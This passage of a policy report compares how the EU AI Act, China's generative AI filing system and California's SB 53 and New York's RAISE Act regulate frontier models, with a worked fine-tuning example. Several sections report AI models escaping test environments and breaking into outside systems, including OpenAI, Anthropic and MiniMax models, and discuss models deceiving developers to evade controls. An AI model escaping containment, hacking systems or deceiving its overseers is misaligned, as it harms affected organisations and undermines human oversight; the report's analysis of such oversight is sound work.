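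The stricter duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning those with "high impact capabilities". *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Its criteria include test results, the number of users and access to tools, according to its published answers. These criteria help make up for the crudeness of a compute threshold, which some American state laws also use. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10<sup>25</sup> in July 2026.

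Under Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. The Commission should therefore often learn of a model before it is finished. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model.

A provider can also contest the classification. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. Low test scores alone would be weak evidence of that.

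### Documents, tests and reports

Article 53 mostly requires providers to document their models. A provider has to keep a technical file on how it trained and tested its model and give this file to the AI Office on request. It also has to give downstream developers a shorter set of documents, which should explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for them to build on it lawfully. These documents cover the model's intended tasks, the form and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider also needs a copyright policy and has to publish a summary of the training data. A chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that providers based outside Europe must appoint a representative there. Free open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless they pose systemic risk.

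A developer can learn from the documents only what the provider knows. The provider must keep them up to date, so they should eventually include abilities that users discover after release.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, most of which appear in the copy of the *EU AI Act* at compliance-ai-h.pages.dev. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack.

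The Act does not specify which tests to run, how long they should last or how much risk is acceptable. The separate General-Purpose AI Code of Practice answers some of these questions.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but *Article 55*, as reproduced on euaiact.com, requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

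A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will measure the risks of such a model and which levels of risk it will accept. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. During training it runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of computation. It then carries out a full assessment of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Testers are supposed to try as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a capable person trying to misuse it would. Outside evaluators should also take part, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

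If the provider considers the remaining risks acceptable, it can release the model. It sends the AI Office a report explaining this judgement by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report first. The AI Office can object, but the provider does not have to wait for an answer.

After release, the signatory monitors how people use the model and gives some independent researchers free access, including to versions with fewer safeguards. It must do a new full assessment when it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computation for each answer, a major change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better tests. If the signatory is making the change itself, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version.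 For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

These rules directly address the gains after release that Davidson and colleagues measured. They are less effective when the gain comes from someone else's product, because a provider may not know that a customer has connected its model to a powerful agent. The provider also decides for itself whether a change is large enough to matter.

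The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The same legal duties apply to Meta, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code should expect more requests for information.

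### A small firm that fine-tunes a model

Under the guidelines, as PYMNTS quotes them, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission judges this by whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the one-third figure as an indicative criterion, so it isn't a strict limit.

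Suppose the software company behind the furniture shop's chat app has ten employees. It uses a provider's API to fine-tune a model on 20,000 old complaints and their replies, about 10 million tokens in all, with three passes through the text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the model has 200 billion parameters, the job takes 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>7</sup>), or about 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

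The company probably doesn't know how much computation the original training took, in which case the guidelines provide a substitute threshold. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it as a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. The company's training job is about 90,000 times smaller than the first figure and about 900 times smaller than the second. To reach the first, it would have to train the model on nearly three trillion tokens.

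The company is therefore not a model provider, but it still has duties as the maker of a product. Since August 2026 it has had to make sure the shop's customers know they are talking to an AI. If it sold a version that decided who could buy furniture on credit, it would also have to follow the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems once they apply.

If the company did cross the threshold, its duties would be lighter than the original provider's. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the company would only have to document the modification. But if the model posed systemic risk, the company would also have to meet the stricter duties.

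A small firm can also become a provider by accident. According to the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, if a model's provider has explicitly excluded use in the EU and a developer still puts the model into a product sold there, the law treats the developer as the model's provider. The ten-person company should therefore check the terms of its API contract before it worries about computation.

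The one-third test protects thousands of small firms from rules meant for large ones, but compute is the wrong measure for some dangerous changes. Fine-tuning can strip a model's safeguards with very little compute, and most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied would also fall far below the threshold. Since the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a modification below the threshold had caused a significant change, and a small firm can't easily predict when it would do so.

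### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has four main powers over providers.

| Article | Power | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The information it has must be insufficient, or it must be investigating a systemic risk |
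| 93 | Tell a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A demand to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have broken the rules deliberately or through negligence, and has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings |

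Testing through an ordinary customer's API would leave the Commission with the limits that Engler described. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, lets the Commission demand the weights, the source code, access to the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off its logs so that the company can't see the testers' questions.

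Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, when there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

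A provider that sells a model only through an API could carry out such an order by blocking access from the EU, and the software company's fine-tuned version would stop working too. Article 93 does not guarantee developers any notice or time to switch to another model. Developers faced this problem in 2026, when a US order forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. If the weights were public, an order could only stop the provider from distributing them further.

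Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the rules also apply to companies based outside Europe, and that a provider can be fined simply for refusing an information request.

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main change delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for most of these systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. From December 2, 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse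 material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, but it did expand the AI Office's responsibilities. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission says that the office now also supervises AI products whose maker built the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office also opened a channel through which downstream developers can report a provider they suspect of breaking the Act. The ten-person company could use it if its provider withholds documents.

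Before August 2026, the AI Office could only ask providers for information and talk to them. It intends to continue these talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission says it may use formal powers when talks are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to an Agence Europe report cited in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

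By then several companies had lost control of models during tests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to get their models under control. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also mentioned recalls, the first time the Commission had done so over particular incidents.

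A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, but did not name the companies.

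These cases may show whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act on laboratory accidents. The Commission told Soares that the duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale. He sees no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply before then. If the narrower reading is right, a provider could keep a dangerous model for internal use and stay largely outside the Commission's reach.

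Incident reporting has not worked perfectly either. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The Commission could not yet impose fines at the time. The case shows how much the AI Office depends on companies to report incidents, especially before a model is on sale, when no customers can complain.

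### Cost, vague risks and too few staff

Companies complain that complying with the Act is expensive, and the EU has partly agreed. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, compliance has been more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. These delays mainly affect high-risk systems, and the case for relief is weaker for the largest models. In 2024, training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost an estimated tens of millions of euros, so a company that could afford to train one could probably afford to test it. That may change as computation becomes cheaper and smaller companies cross the threshold, which is a good reason for the Commission to use its power to raise the threshold.

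Critics also find the idea of systemic risk too vague. The legal definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers significant effects on the EU market and foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples ranging from help with biological weapons to large-scale discrimination and disinformation. A company could reasonably wonder which of these to test for, but a narrow list written in 2024 might have left out a dangerous ability that a model acquired in 2026. The Code is a compromise under which providers must fully assess four named risks and are expected to look for others. It gives less guidance on how much risk is too much, because each provider proposes its own limits and the AI Office judges whether they are strict enough.

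The staffing problem is harder to answer. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a parliamentary reply, saying that the AI Office's safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

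The Commission can get help from its Scientific Panel, and it can hire independent experts to run tests. The panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, to discuss models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Providers also do most of the testing themselves, so the AI Office can concentrate on checking their work. But outside experts must not have close ties to the companies whose models they test, and Christoph notes that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The safety unit has little more than one person for each of the more than 30 providers it supervises, and some providers release several new models a year.

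## China's filing and registration system

In China, officials must test a chatbot before a company can offer it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issues a filing number only once the officials are satisfied. In the EU, by contrast, a provider can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to respond to its report. China's system is close to approval regulation, although the officials mainly check the content of a model's answers rather than its abilities.

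### How a filing became a review

Seven national authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not research or use inside an organisation. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that in practice this requirement applies to every AI service open to the public, including APIs.

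The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, was much harsher. It would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars and companies, including Baidu, got the rules softened. At the time, ChatGPT had just shown that Chinese models were behind, and China's economy was weak.

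Article 17 refers to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which gives a company ten working days after launch to file its details. The article doesn't say that a company must wait for permission, but officials added a stricter procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found two procedures in use. The older algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the newer "large model" filing involved several rounds of testing by the authorities. One of the lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

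Scholars have disagreed about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public services. But a company is unlikely to fail outright, because it can adjust its model and try again. According to Pi and colleagues, a company that skips the process risks fines and the forced removal of its product. Some app stores also won't list a new app without a number.

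The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, lists six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet regulator and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, including a user agreement, a privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses its own service, writes a security report and sets up test accounts.
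4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and resubmits.
6. The CAC reviews the documents and the model again and issues a filing number.

The company has to supply some test accounts with its extra content filters switched on and some with them off. Officials can therefore see the model's output without those filters, which an ordinary API customer usually cannot see. But they don't get the weights, which the European Commission can demand.

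The CAC doesn't state in its notices how long the process takes. The number of testing rounds varies, and Bit Wise reports that some companies may be stuck in testing for a long time.

### What the tests look for

Companies test their services against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues say it works as the benchmark for filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it and also have to follow it.

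The provider writes three sets of questions and updates them at least once a month. Testers then draw a random sample from each.

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model produce prohibited or harmful content? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
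| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

Because of the third test, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroes, as well as gender, age and health. A model must be able to discuss all of these topics without saying anything prohibited.

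The first eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false information. Nine more concern discrimination. Another twelve cover commercial wrongdoing, such as copyright infringement, and violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers, which matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine.

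The list does not include hacking, biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. A request for help with a bomb would presumably fall under terrorism or a general entry for illegal content. Even then, the test would show only whether the model refused, not what it could do for someone who got around the refusal or connected it to other tools. The standard also directs providers to look for hidden backdoors and guard against attacks on the model, but these steps protect the model rather than measure its abilities.

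The pass mark also makes more sense for political content than for dangerous instructions. A model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the authorities might tolerate some mistakes because a chatbot gives each answer to one person, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does much less damage than a post that millions of people share. But a single answer explaining how to make a weapon could cause serious harm if it reached the wrong person.

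It is unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. CSET doubts that the standard's tougher provisions are enforceable when Chinese companies are releasing models so quickly. In 2024, no official account described what the authorities themselves tested, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content was the priority.

### Registration for products that call a filed model

A company that builds on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration. Suppose the ten-person software company that makes the furniture shop's chat app is in China. Selling the app to shops rather than consumers probably doesn't exempt it. The law firm Han Kun (2023) advised that a product sold to businesses is still likely to count as a public service if the businesses use it to serve the public, for example in customer service.

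The company could call a filed model through an API or develop a model of its own.

| | App that calls a filed model | App that runs on the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Registration | Filing |
| Who handles it | The local internet regulator | The provincial regulator, then the CAC |
| Security assessment report | Not required | Required |
| Review | Simpler, mainly to keep a record | Tests by the province and a second review by the CAC |
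| What the company receives | A registration number | A filing number |

According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on November 20, an app must display the name and number of the model it uses, either prominently or on its product page. Users could therefore find out which model was answering them, and officials could look up which registered apps would stop working if they suspended a model.

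Registration is for apps that call a filed model "directly", but the notice doesn't specify whether a model still qualifies after the company fine-tunes it on old complaints. The EU's one-third test is crude, but it gives the company a number to work with.

### How many services have gone through

MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) gives the official totals for the end of 2024, and its *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for the end of 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the total for June 2026, and the CAC's November notice gives the latest.

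| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | Not reported |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026 the CAC accepted 133 filings, about two a day. That is more than three times the average rate in 2024. Local offices registered another 224 applications in those months.

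The registration total, 598 applications at the end of June, still looks small for a country with so many software companies. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first stage of a clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules. This is far more than the number registered, so many products probably reach users without being filed or registered, though some of the 14,000 may have been registered products with other faults.

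### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to cover AI. The revised Article 20, as quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring and security regulation. Rules on services that imitate human interaction came into force in July 2026.

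In July and August 2026, the CAC also accepted its first seven filings for models that run on a phone. These models could be difficult to supervise because their answers do not have to pass through the provider's servers. The national standard therefore requires a keyword filter on the phone, stored safety logs, and updates whenever the phone is online.

The government has begun to discuss more serious dangers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that an official AI safety framework recognises weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks. The framework's September 2025 revision also lists agents as a risk, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concluded in October 2026 that China's binding rules did not yet cover them. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026)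 reports that the authorities are building a new safety test for models that addresses data leaks and false answers, among other risks. China's planning agency has called for faster work on a general AI law.

### Open weights and internal use

The filing system regulates services, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a laboratory test, as OpenAI's did, the company would not have broken any filing rule, though other laws might apply. Han Kun warned, however, that a trial version with enough users may already count as a service to the public and therefore be subject to the rules.

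Publishing a model's weights also seems to fall outside the system. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service through an interface such as a chat window or an API, and publishing a downloadable file doesn't obviously count. Anyone who used the file to run a chatbot for the Chinese public would still need to file, but the CAC can't require filing from people who run the model privately or abroad.

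In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat all its rivals in a blind test of web programming, and published the weights eleven days later. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open weights help China cope with its shortage of computing power and let government and military users run models offline. They also describe the legal scholar Chen Bing's proposal for three levels of control. Ordinary open models would need only a filing, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive would generally stay unpublished. The proposal is not law, but the Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

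### Can prior review keep up with releases?

China's experience shows that officials can review AI services before launch without halting the industry. The CAC has accepted filings faster every year, while Chinese companies have released some of the world's best open models. DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Some local governments reward companies for registering, including Shenzhen, which pays up to one million yuan per algorithm.

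However, the official totals leave out companies that are still waiting or have given up. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which only about 45% had been filed. But 60 belonged to research institutions that may never have wanted to launch a service. Companies can also avoid delays by selling to businesses or launching abroad first. Some of the speed may come from not reviewing each new version. A provider has to report changes to its filed information within ten working days, and after a major update the standard requires only an internal reassessment. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing, although it listed more than 1,100 services.

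A stronger objection is that China reviews the wrong things. China designed the filing process to control content, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticises the process for serving state control while giving individuals little help when something goes wrong. A model could pass every test in the standard and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China could use the same procedure for dangerous abilities. Compliance Week expects that a dangerous model would go first to government agencies and trusted institutions, then to customers through a monitored API, with a weaker version for consumers later. The CAC already has the power to delay a service, and such a power is hard to create quickly. But AISI's experiments show that tests of hacking ability need specialists,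 good tools and a lot of computing time. The CAC could hardly run them on two services a day, so it would have to pick out a few models for closer study. The speed of today's content reviews is therefore a poor guide to how long a review of dangerous abilities would take.

For now, Chinese companies make many of these decisions themselves. MiniMax found that its M4 model could break some modern encryption schemes, escape from a test environment and attack the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. None of the standard's three question tests would have revealed those abilities.

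## California's and New York's disclosure laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lets AI companies write their own safety rules but requires them to publish and follow them. Unlike in China, a company doesn't have to wait for officials to test its model. The law also gives the state no power to order a model withdrawn, as the European Commission has. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026.

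The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to manage the risks but makes them disclose enough for others to check. SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on checking them.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous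 calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

The ten-person company behind the furniture shop's chat app would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computation. The company's training job used nearly three million times less. But the company would get less help from SB 53 than from the EU's AI Act, because SB 53 doesn't require providers to give downstream developers any unpublished documents.

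### What companies must disclose

SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law leaves invented facts and biased decisions to other laws.

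| What the company must disclose | Who must do it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large developers | Review it every year and publish major changes within 30 days | The public |
| A report on each new or substantially changed frontier model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time of release | The public |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
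| A critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| An incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | The police or another suitable authority |

In the framework, the company explains how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, and how it protects the weights from theft. The framework also has to cover models the company uses only internally, a point lawyers still dispute in Europe. A large developer's release report summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require the company to use any. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

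The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt. Otherwise, the harm must be catastrophic, or the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A model could therefore break into another company's computers and cause $10 million in damage without injuring anyone, and the incident might never be reported to the state.

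SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that reporting a danger contributed to being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

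Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection under SB 53. The law's whistleblower provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models or a salesperson who hears about a failed test may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but it is less useful to those who notice a danger that breaks no law. Such dangers are likely to be common when companies write their own rules.

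### If a disclosed risk looks unacceptable

Suppose a large developer reports on release day that its new model can give beginners useful help with making a dangerous virus, that its filters block most such requests, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A state official who disagrees can do little under SB 53, which sets no limit on risk and gives the state no power to test the model, delay its release or withdraw it. If the report is honest and the company has followed its framework, it has complied with the law, and every product built on the model keeps working.

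The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, for making a materially false or misleading statement about the risk, or for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and far below the EU's maximum fine. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the law's civil penalties don't apply to them.

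These rules give companies a reason to promise little, because a strict and detailed framework is easier to break than a vague one. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification.

Disclosure can still lead to action under other laws. State officials can pass incident reports to the Legislature or the federal government, and SB 53 still lets the attorney general use California's other laws. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's restraint, arguing that it leaves room for experimentation and bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a reasonable way to start, given how unreliable tests of AI models are, but it depends on state officials learning about the demonstrated risks.

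### New York, Illinois and Congress

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states that have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Both laws use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under the terms that Hochul announced, the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53.

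New York's law is somewhat tougher. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A federal law could override both states' laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Skadden notes that Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Neither effort has overridden SB 53, which California was still implementing in November 2026.

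Some AI companies want a federal law too. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying the company had shared a draft safety bill with a few congressional offices. SB 53 could serve as a model for a national law, but the advocacy group ARI argued against this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI's main complaint was that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

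### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since rules made too early may entrench bad ideas and rules made too late may leave people unprotected. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first.

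The state may find it hard to hire people to do this work because it is recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies it supervises. Since contributing to the study, one author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

The best-known dispute over compliance concerns OpenAI, which published the framework that SB 53 requires in May 2026. The company promised to assess each new model for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6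 Astra.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The Midas Project has a strong case on this point, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and to summarise the assessments made under it. However, these duties apply only to models above the compute threshold. SB 53 doesn't require a release report to say how much compute a model took to train, and companies usually keep the number secret, so outsiders can't be sure the duties applied to these three models. Even if a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

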